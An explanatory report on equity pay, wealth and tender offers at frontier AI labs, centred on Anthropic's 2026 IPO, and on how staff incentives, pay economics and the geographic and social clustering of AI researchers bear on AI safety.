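# Pay and Concentrated Influence among Frontier AI Lab Staff, and What They Mean for AI Safety

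## Who builds frontier AI, and how does pay in shares work?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. It sold them for $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026), so the listing made many of them rich on paper.

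Some of these employees test the company's models for dangerous behaviour, advise on when to release them, or talk to the officials who write rules for AI. If a delay or an alarming test result lowers the share price, their own shares lose value. Those shares could also make a worried employee rich enough to quit and speak freely, or to fund safety research somewhere else. Which effect is stronger is an open question, and depends a good deal on how the pay works.

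### The labs and their headcounts

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many fields. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Google has been concentrating DeepMind's leadership in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

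Google and Meta have traded on the stock market for years, and engineers in their AI divisions receive shares whose price also depends on advertising and much else. Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI, so their employees' personal wealth is tied to one product line. OpenAI is still private, and investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

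Headcount data is less complete than one would expect for companies of this size. Anthropic's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the company's registration filing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, with no breakdown, so the number of people who train and test the models is smaller by an unknown amount.

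Any headcount for the whole field is a rough guess. Figures for OpenAI's staff are published irregularly. The research group Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that a lab's staff keeps growing at the average rate of the previous six months, and warns that the numbers in press reports may already be months old. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* gives 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic in 2023. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of far larger companies, so total company headcount is a poor guide to their size.

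### From salary to sale

A new employee receives a fixed cash salary, which doesn't depend on how well the company does. Most employees usually also receive a grant of equity, meaning ownership in the company, held as shares or as rights to receive or buy shares. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its cash pay rose by $510 million.

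Young companies often grant equity as stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. American tax rules push companies to set it at the share's estimated value that day, so a new option has no profit in it yet. If the share's value later rises, the employee can buy the share at the strike price and gain the difference. If the value falls below the strike price, the employee has no reason to use the option, and it pays nothing.

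Older and more highly valued companies tend to prefer restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no strike price, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. Private companies often require both that the employee work there long enough and that the company go public or be sold. Without the second condition, employees could owe tax on shares they couldn't sell.

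Employees earn their granted equity by staying at the company, on a schedule called vesting. American technology companies commonly use a four-year schedule in which nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest follows in small steps. People who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. Anthropic has grown so fast that at least 4,360 of its 5,300 employees joined after the end of 2024. On a four-year schedule, none of them would have earned even half of their first grant by the day of the listing.

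Even after equity in a private company vests, staff can't spend its value until they sell the shares. The usual way to sell is a tender offer, in which the company arranges for staff to sell shares to investors it chooses. The company also generally decides when a tender happens, who may join and how much each person may sell. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic launched a tender offer of $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026, open to current and former employees, at a valuation of about $350 billion. Staff who sell early can miss large gains. Anthropic's market value was $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on Nasdaq, according to Cameron.

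A stock market listing lets anyone buy the shares. The company first files a prospectus, a long legal document describing its business, finances and risks. Once trading begins, the value of everyone's holdings changes by the minute with the share price.

Even after a listing, staff usually face a lock-up, a period in which insiders may sell few or none of their shares. It is meant to prevent heavy selling from pushing the price down. Many lock-ups last about six months and end all at once, but Anthropic's ends in stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts that first batch at up to 315 million shares, including those of former employees, consultants and directors who are not founders. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million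 follow between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares can be sold just after the company reports its results for 2026. Those later batches also include outside investors' shares.

Under the schedule, the dates when staff may sell after February follow the company's earnings reports, so employees have a particular reason to care how the company looks in those few weeks. Anthropic also considered making ordinary employees sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Under such a plan, employees set the terms of their sales in advance, while they have no inside information. An engineer who later learned of a bad test result could not rush to sell before the news came out.

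Employees who wait to sell their shares risk a fall in the price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $88.30 on their second. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its 2026 listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### An invented example: 10,000 options

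Suppose an engineer joins a private lab on a salary of $200,000. The lab has one billion shares worth $10 each, so it is valued at $10 billion. It grants her 10,000 options with a strike price of $10, and 2,500 of them vest at the end of each year. On her first day, using them would gain her nothing, because she would pay $10 for a share worth $10.

After two years the share price has reached $60 and the lab holds a tender offer. Half her options have vested, and the lab lets her sell 1,000 shares. She pays $10,000 for them, receives $60,000 and keeps $50,000. After four years all her options have vested and the lab lists its shares at $110, but the lock-up lets her sell only 1,000 more on the first day, for a gain of $100,000. She cannot sell the other 8,000 until the end of her fifth year.

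The amount she ends up with depends on the share price at that point. The figures below are before tax and assume the lab still has one billion shares.

| Share price when the lock-up ends | Valuation of the lab | Gain on the last 8,000 options | Total gain on all 10,000 | Salary over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 billion | $0 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $60 | $60 billion | $400,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |
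| $110 | $110 billion | $800,000 | $950,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $210 | $210 billion | $1,600,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,000,000 |

The rule behind the table is short. With N options, a strike price K, a company valuation V and S shares in existence, the gain is

N × (V/S − K)

whenever V/S, the share price, is above K, and zero otherwise. Her salary appears nowhere in it. A more senior hire would probably get a larger N, but once the lab has made the grant, a pay rise does nothing to it. At $110 a share, a 10% fall in the price costs her $88,000 on the options she still holds, which is more than five months' salary. A 10% raise would bring her $20,000 a year.

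The value of an employee's shares depends on the share price, and the headline valuation is only a proxy for it. If the lab raises $11 billion by issuing 100 million new shares at the current price of $110, its valuation rises by $11 billion, but her existing shares are worth no more than before. News reports of a rising valuation can therefore overstate what staff have gained.

Real options can be even closer to plain shares than hers. Anthropic's average strike was $2.91 and its offer price was $83, so about 96 cents of every dollar in the share price was gain for the option holder. Strikes probably vary widely around that average, since someone who joined when the company was small would have a much lower strike than someone who joined in 2026.

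### Where safety work meets the share price

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Staff test whether a new model will help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or evade monitoring. Someone then decides whether the results are good enough to release the model, and with what restrictions. Researchers also try to make models more reliable and to understand why they behave as they do. Safety work includes influencing public rules, which lab staff do by advising legislators and drafting their employers' positions. Outsiders do some of the testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

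Most of a lab employee's work will never affect the share price, but a few decisions could. The clearest example is a tester's judgement that a model is not ready, because a delayed model earns nothing while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the previous quarter, and Dina describes growth as the main question for some investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors'. Holding back a strong model for safety reasons could hurt sales in much the same way.

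Research into a model's flaws also uses computing power that customers could otherwise rent, at a company that spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in half a year. Managers can also change what staff focus on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its workers to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base as its own listing approaches. The report concerns revenue and users, so it is not evidence that safety work has suffered, but it does show that a coming listing can change what a lab asks of its staff.

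Anyone who owns shares in a lab and drafts what it tells the public about AI's dangers also has a financial stake in how frightening the text sounds. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, read Anthropic's first public prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. This is one reader's judgment, based on comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that within about a week the company had filed an amended version with new text on AI safety.

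The incentive is less obvious for public rules. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that slows every lab leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of its development only if the whole industry does. A shareholder could hold that view out of self-interest, but someone who owned no shares could also hold it because they thought slowing down alone was futile. Owning shares can also encourage caution, since a disastrous release would lower their price. But it gives employees less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders or that happen after they have sold their shares.

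An employee in any of these positions has a conflict of interest, a situation in which a personal stake could bias a professional judgement. A conflict can exist even if nobody has behaved badly, and a person who has one may still judge well. Anthropic's structure reflects this concern. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and says that trustees with no financial stake generally choose most of its directors.

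Regulatory capture is the corresponding problem in government, where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Officials who depend on an industry for technical knowledge, or hope to work in it later, may come to see problems as the industry does. Political economy is the wider study of how money and power shape public decisions. In AI safety, this means studying how money, jobs and power affect which AI risks people study, disclose and regulate.

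The wealth of lab staff could affect AI safety through three channels. The most direct is staff incentives, because owning shares may change how people judge risks and whether they speak up or leave. The second is relations with government, which are affected when lab money reaches politicians or when public agencies lose experts they need to better-paid jobs at the companies they oversee. The third is public trust, because few people can check a lab's safety claims for themselves, so many will judge them partly by who profits. Dina reported that while Anthropic's chief executive and president rang the opening bell on November 19, protesters outside were calling for a freeze on AI.

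## How much do lab staff earn, and why so much?

*OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees. This excludes salaries, which start above $200,000 for many roles. The Wall Street Journal took the number from financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors, so it is better grounded than most figures about lab pay. However, it is an accounting cost, and companies generally value a stock award on the day they grant it and spread that value over the vesting period. The average therefore measures what OpenAI intended to pay, and employees may end up with much more or much less.

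OpenAI pays far more in stock per employee than any earlier technology startup did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, dwarfing every tech startup* puts the average at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid in stock before they went public, which implies a norm of roughly $44,000. Google came closest. Fore puts its average before listing at about $250,000 after inflation, one-sixth of OpenAI's, while The Decoder puts OpenAI's average at more than seven times Google's. OpenAI's stock pay came to 46.2% of its projected 2025 revenue. In the year before each company went public, the share was 32.6% at the data company Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook, and it averaged about 6% across 18 companies.

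These ratios may make OpenAI look more generous than it was. An average of $1.5 million for 4,000 people is $6 billion, or about 1.2% of the company's $500 billion valuation in October 2025. Google's 14.6% of its roughly $1.5 billion revenue in 2003 was a little over $200 million, or about 1% of its $23 billion valuation at listing. By this measure, the two companies gave staff a similar share of their value each year. OpenAI's share was worth far more per person because investors valued the company so highly relative to its sales and headcount.

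### What staff have turned into cash

OpenAI's largest known tender offer took place in October 2025. Reuters reported at the time that current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, which means many staff who could have sold more kept their shares.

OpenAI has completed at least eight such sales over five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The October sale alone would be about 70% of that. Wilson also cites an estimate by The Information that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion in total. That estimate includes early investors, although headlines credited the whole sum to staff, so subtracting OpenAI's $9 billion doesn't give the amount that Anthropic's employees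 received.

Anthropic first bought back shares from staff in May 2025, after investors valued the company at $58 billion. A larger sale in early 2026 raised less than the $6 billion that investors wanted to spend, because employees held on to their shares ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg summary in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Holding has been the right choice so far. Their reluctance to sell suggests that many lab employees value their shares more highly than professional investors do, which makes shares a cheap way for a lab to pay them.

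### Meta's offers

The highest reported figures come from the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages of up to $300 million over four years, with large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity that recruits gave up by leaving their employers. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, reportedly received hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion but joined Meta a few months later.

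The hires are confirmed, but most of the sums are known only from press reports that rely on unnamed people, and the largest are maximums. The Wall Street Journal's figure for Tulloch depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price over at least six years, and Meta called the description inaccurate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved to Meta, publicly denied receiving one. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior roles attracted offers on that scale and that the money was not a signing bonus.

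Even if all the reports are accurate, they concern perhaps a few dozen people. The effect on everyone else's pay is easier to document. OpenAI responded with faster vesting for new employees and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, and it expects its stock pay to grow by $3 billion a year through 2030.

### Anthropic's $44 million average

Anthropic's listing produced the most quoted number of all, an average of $44 million per employee. Anyone can rebuild it from the company's filing. Besides the 1.8 billion options, Cameron counted about 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price each option was worth $80.09 after the average strike price, and each other award $83:

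1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

Divided among 5,300 employees, that is about $44 million each. The final prospectus has more exact counts of 1.774 billion options and 1.027 billion restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). These are worth $232.5 billion, or about $227 billion after subtracting the $5.2 billion employees would pay to exercise the options. This lowers the average to $43 million, a small correction compared with the other problems.

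The biggest problem with the average is that holdings are skewed. Hill, an investment firm that specialises in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million at the offer price. If 2,800 did, the remaining 2,500 had at most $25 billion between them, or 11% of the pool. The median employee would have held a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. This is still a fortune, but the average is a poor guide to what either an engineer who joined in 2021 or a policy researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 holds, because their positions are very different.

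The 5,300 people in the calculation also don't match the people who hold the awards. Former employees can hold options too, and counting theirs makes the average for current staff too high. The pool leaves out shares that employees already own outright, which makes the average too low. The filing doesn't break down holdings by person, so the net error is unknown.

Staff also don't yet own much of this money. None of the restricted stock units in the count, which make up $85 billion of the pool (more than a third), had met their service condition on the day of the listing. Some of the options are probably unvested too. Staff will also owe a large part of the money in tax. The United States generally taxes restricted stock units as wages when employees receive the shares, and it taxes the gain on many options the same way when employees exercise them. For a Californian with an income in the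 millions, the top federal rate of 37% and the top state rate of 13.3% add up to about half.

Staff couldn't sell most of their vested shares on the first day. The 315 million shares that MarketWatch counted as available for sale were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, non-founder employees can sell another 35% of their stock after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, more shares become available for sale roughly every two weeks following each earnings report, until the restrictions end.

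The share price could be very different by then. The shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They fell as low as $73.85 that week, then recovered to $106.45 by November 30 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). The latest available price is $119.68, from the middle of trading on December 3 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*). AI stocks in general dropped sharply the next day (Choe, 2026, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*).

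| Anthropic share price | Value of staff awards after strike prices | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, week of November 23) | $202 billion | $38 million |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $227 billion | $43 million |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $267 billion | $50 million |
| $119.68 (December 3) | $330 billion | $62 million |

Between the low and the December price lie $24 million per employee and less than two weeks.

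The counts of the very rich are just as sensitive. CNBC reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more at the offer price. Hill puts the number at 598, excluding founders (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*), which is compatible with CNBC's figure. Both are estimates, because there is no public list of what each employee owns, and both should be higher at December's price. For comparison, SpaceX listed in June at a higher valuation, and roughly 400 of its current and former employees then passed $100 million, according to Fortune (2026).

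A larger figure of about $430 billion has also circulated as the wealth of Anthropic's "staff", but it includes the seven co-founders, who hold about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Together, their shares were worth $163 billion at the first day's closing price, more than a third of the total. The founders have pledged to give most of this wealth away. Altman, by contrast, owned no OpenAI equity as of February 2026.

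### High pay and lucky timing

OpenAI's $1.5 million and Anthropic's $44 million measure different things. The OpenAI figure is a year's pay, valued mostly at the time of the grant, while the Anthropic figure is the value of several years' grants after an enormous rise in the share price.

The two parts are easy to separate for Anthropic's options, because the strike price is roughly what a share was worth on the day of the grant. The shares covered by those 1.774 billion options were worth about $5 billion when Anthropic granted the options and $147 billion at the offer price. The $142 billion increase came from investors raising their estimate of the company's value, not from a decision by Anthropic to pay its staff that much more.

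The restricted stock units are harder to split because the reports on the filing give no average value at grant, but hiring dates give some idea. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees in December 2025, when its valuation was $183 billion, according to Fortune (2025). At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. A grant from that December would have grown up to sixfold, or somewhat less after dilution from new shares. Most of the roughly 3,000 people hired later missed part of that rise, and those who joined after the company reached a $900 billion valuation in the spring missed nearly all of it. Two colleagues doing the same safety tests, hired a year apart on similar terms, could differ in wealth by tens of millions of dollars.

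So a theory of why labs pay so much only has to explain the grants. These are large enough to need explaining.

### Superstars and expensive computers

Explanations of such high pay usually start with *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), in which the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. He argued that audiences don't regard several mediocre singers as a substitute for one excellent singer, and that recording lets the excellent singer serve millions of people at little more cost than serving a thousand. Together these turn a small difference in talent into a huge difference in income.

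AI research fits both conditions fairly well. A lab can copy an improvement in a model to every customer at once, and ten average researchers may never find the idea that one very good researcher finds. Small differences in skill are also worth more because computing is so expensive. Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. A researcher who found a way to do the same work for 1% less would save about $180 million a year. If the next-best candidate would have saved 0.9%, a tenth less, the better researcher is worth about $18 million a year more to the lab.

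*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that a company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres might as well spend a small percentage of that on people. This argument works for Meta, where a package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, about 0.1% of the company's roughly $72 billion in capital spending in 2025. It works less well for OpenAI, whose $6 billion in stock pay was close to half its revenue and was not negligible next to its computing bill.

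A more basic problem is that Rosen's model predicts extreme pay for a few people at the top and ordinary pay for everybody else. Yet OpenAI's average covers about 4,000 employees, and Hill's estimates imply that more than half of Anthropic's staff are worth over $10 million. Those employees include recruiters and accountants, who are not superstars in Rosen's sense. The model also assumes that buyers can tell who is best, which is doubtful when hundreds of people contribute to one AI model. Meta may have paid partly for knowledge of how rivals train their systems, and the price of that knowledge depends on where a person last worked. Rosen's model seems to explain the nine-figure offers made to dozens of people, but little about the pay of the thousands below them.

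### Freedom to leave

Those people can only make employers compete for them if they are free to change jobs. California has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, although trade secret law still limits what she may take with her. In a state that enforces such clauses, her employer would have less reason to match an outside offer.

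The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues' *Locked In?* (2022) found that the ban raised job moves by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. A 4% effect is too small to explain the difference between $44,000 in stock and $1.5 million, though the effect may be larger where a handful of rich companies want the same few hundred people. The timing doesn't fit either, because California's rule is a century and a half old and lab pay took off after 2022. The law probably allows competition between labs to raise pay, while the competition itself comes from investors' willingness to fund several labs at once.

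### Shares as a way to keep people

None of this explains why labs pay in shares rather than cash. In *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), the Stanford economist Paul Oyer doubted the popular explanation that owning shares makes employees work harder, because an ordinary employee has almost no influence on the share price. At Anthropic, which is worth $1.1 trillion, an employee with $44 million in shares owns 0.004% of the company. If a year of her work raises the company's value by $1 million, her shares gain about $40.

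Oyer argued that shares help to retain people. When an industry booms, rivals offer more, and an employer has to keep renegotiating salaries or lose staff. Suppose an employee's best outside offer is

O = a + bP

where P is her employer's share price, a is the part of the offer that doesn't change and b is the amount by which the offer rises for each extra dollar on the price. An employer that pays a salary of a and grants b shares will match the offer at any price, with no renegotiation. The scheme works only if the employer's fortunes and its rivals' offers rise and fall together.

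OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in about a year, and Anthropic's grew even faster. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer used data on American companies to test competing explanations for why firms grant options so widely. They found that two explanations fitted the data much better than motivation did: options help retain employees, and they attract people who are optimistic about the company. Anthropic's staff, who declined to sell shares at a $350 billion valuation, seem to fit the second explanation.

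The retention argument has weak points in this industry. Meta paid recruits for the equity they forfeited, so they did not bear the loss of leaving. Equity can also grow too valuable to retain people, since an early Anthropic engineer with $100 million in vested stock no longer needs to work. And retention does not follow pay very closely. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, which made the largest offers. Some people may stay because they believe in a lab's mission.

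Oyer's point about motivation applies to everyday effort but not to the rare decision that significantly changes the company's value. If a delayed release cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the employee who gained $40 for a year's good work would lose $440,000.

### London and China

Google DeepMind pays in shares of its parent company, whose price depends on much besides AI. DeepMind's pay was high early on. The New York Times estimated staffing costs of around $345,000 per employee in the lab's first years under Google, which bought it in 2014. DeepMind can also retain staff with non-competes, which Californian labs can't use. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in London had non-competes of up to a year, during which the company paid them not to work for rivals. If freedom to change employers raises pay, London researchers should earn less than equally good colleagues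 in California, but no public data allow that comparison.

China offers a rougher test. Its labour law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer compensates them. DeepSeek, a lab owned by the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, recruits many of its researchers straight from university. In early 2025 its job adverts offered up to about 1.5 million yuan ($210,000) a year, roughly the starting salary at OpenAI before stock. Some staff at Chinese labs do hold shares that they may eventually sell, since Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, though at valuations far below those of the American labs.

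DeepSeek's models still came close to the American frontier. A lab can evidently build very capable AI without making its staff multimillionaires, at least where rivals don't offer to. This is evidence that Californian pay is high because of how much money investors have put behind a few labs competing for the same people, rather than because the work itself requires it.

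## How concentrated are the people who build frontier AI?

Many of the companies bidding for these researchers are within an hour's drive of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Meta and Google have theirs 30 to 40 miles south, also in the Bay Area. The labs don't publish how many of their staff work in each city, so estimates rely on indirect data such as LinkedIn profiles or job adverts. Estimates of the Bay Area's share range from 13% to 80%, depending on the data used.

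### Counting by city

The lowest figure comes from the property company CBRE, which uses LinkedIn data to find technology workers with AI skills. CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) counts 751,000 of them in the United States and Canada, 45% more than a year earlier. The Bay Area has 98,699 and New York 67,949, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*. This group is very broad and includes bank employees who build fraud detectors as well as people who train Claude. Some of the growth probably comes from people who added AI skills to their profiles without changing jobs.

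Job adverts give a much higher share. *AI Engineering* (2026), a tally by an online job board, placed 48% of the AI adverts it could locate in the Bay Area in April 2026, 10% in New York and 6% in London. The board could not locate about 1,500 of its 6,450 adverts. If none of those were for Bay Area jobs, the Bay Area's share would fall to 37%. The board also chooses which employers to track, so both Bay Area figures are rough.

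| Source | What it counts | Bay Area share |
|---|---|---|
| CBRE and The Next Web, mid-2026 | Technology workers with AI skills, US and Canada | 13% |
| *AI Engineering*, April 2026 | Adverts for AI jobs worldwide | 37% to 48% |
| CBRE, since 2020 | Venture capital for US AI companies | 80% |

The share is higher for measures more closely tied to the labs. A few enormous funding rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic make up much of the venture capital, so the 80% shows where investors' money went but is a poor measure of where most AI workers live. The true share for frontier lab researchers is probably well above 13%, but none of these sources measures it directly.

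London's place in the field rests mostly on DeepMind, which started there in 2010. DeepMind's hold on European talent has weakened, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The company made 49% of the research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, all Californian companies. The research firm Zeki Data compiled the data from public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers and sales staff.

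The available counts for China mostly use published papers. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) uses the affiliations of every author with a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs. Paper counts favour universities and miss work that companies keep secret. They are an especially poor guide to Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and to Alibaba, whose Qwen team led one of the conference's best papers. Moonshot AI and ByteDance's model team are in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres away, so China's leading labs are more spread out than America's.

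### Why the clusters last

Economists have explained such clusters in much the same way since Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that the secrets of a local trade are "in the air". Employers go where the specialists are, specialists go where they can change jobs without moving, and both learn from their neighbours. Enrico Moretti, in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), found that ten cities had 70% of American inventors in computer science. He also found that inventors produced more patents after moving to a larger cluster, which suggests that clusters make people more productive as well as attracting those who already are.

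Job-hopping is one way the knowledge spreads. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer industry employees in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in other American clusters. It found similar rates elsewhere in California, which fits the state's refusal to enforce non-competes. Employers lose some of the people they trained but can hire people trained by neighbouring companies.

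Secrecy probably makes proximity more important. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers in 2025, according to Nolan. When labs publish less, rivals have to learn their methods by hiring or talking to people who know them, and both are easier nearby. Venture capitalists also tend to fund companies close to their own offices, so a researcher who leaves a lab to found a startup has good reason to stay in the area.

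American AI workers also cluster by industry. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that AI workers leaving jobs in every US sector, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing, were more likely to move to technology companies than other workers leaving the same sector. In Europe, the most central employers in the network of job moves came from several industries. The comparison uses moves in 2022, before most of the labs' growth, so the American pattern may be stronger now.

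High housing costs should reduce this concentration by giving people a reason to leave. Delouya (2026), in *‘A million dollars over asking’*, described an AI-driven surge in San Francisco's housing market in August, and ABC7 San Francisco's *AI IPO boom set to transform San Francisco* (2026) reported that officials and estate agents saw early signs in June. Both reports came before Anthropic's listing, so any effect by then must have come from salaries, tender offers and buyers' expectations. Neither report separates AI money from other causes, such as interest rates and how little the city builds. Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida's *Cash to Spend* found that earlier Californian listings raised house prices near the companies' headquarters, so an effect is plausible, but its size in San Francisco is not yet known.

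### Careers, nationality and gender

The people who build frontier AI are even more concentrated socially than geographically. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another lab started by former OpenAI staff. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) mapped links like these and found a small, dense network with OpenAI at its centre. Such maps rely on well-known people, whose moves are more public, so they may exaggerate how closely connected ordinary engineers are.

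In larger groups, the moves are lopsided. In 2025, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic to moves in the other direction was almost 11 to 1, according to SignalFire figures in Fortune (2025). Fast hiring also keeps reducing the old network's share of staff. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, according to Zeki's data. At that rate, around 60% of them have been there for less than a year.

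Shared universities probably matter too, since two of the top five American AI programmes are in the Bay Area, according to CBRE. But there is little public data on where lab staff studied. Nationality is better documented, at least for AI researchers in general. The think tank MacroPolo used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy and found that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China and 37% from the United States. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI, estimates in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research.

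By nationality, the builders are quite diverse, although two countries dominate. The supply of foreign researchers to the United States may be shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since the 2010s. China is also training more of its own. Zegart and Johnston's 2025 study for the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China, but about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) therefore goes a little too far when it describes DeepSeek's staff as entirely domestic.

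Men are a large majority of AI staff. *AI's Missing Link* (Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza, 2024) found that 22% of about 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide were women. The best-known figures for the labs themselves are old. *Discriminating Systems*, a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, put the share of women at 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

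Some safety researchers also know each other from outside work, through the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Both communities took the danger of advanced AI seriously years before most academics or politicians did, and they have many members in the Bay Area.

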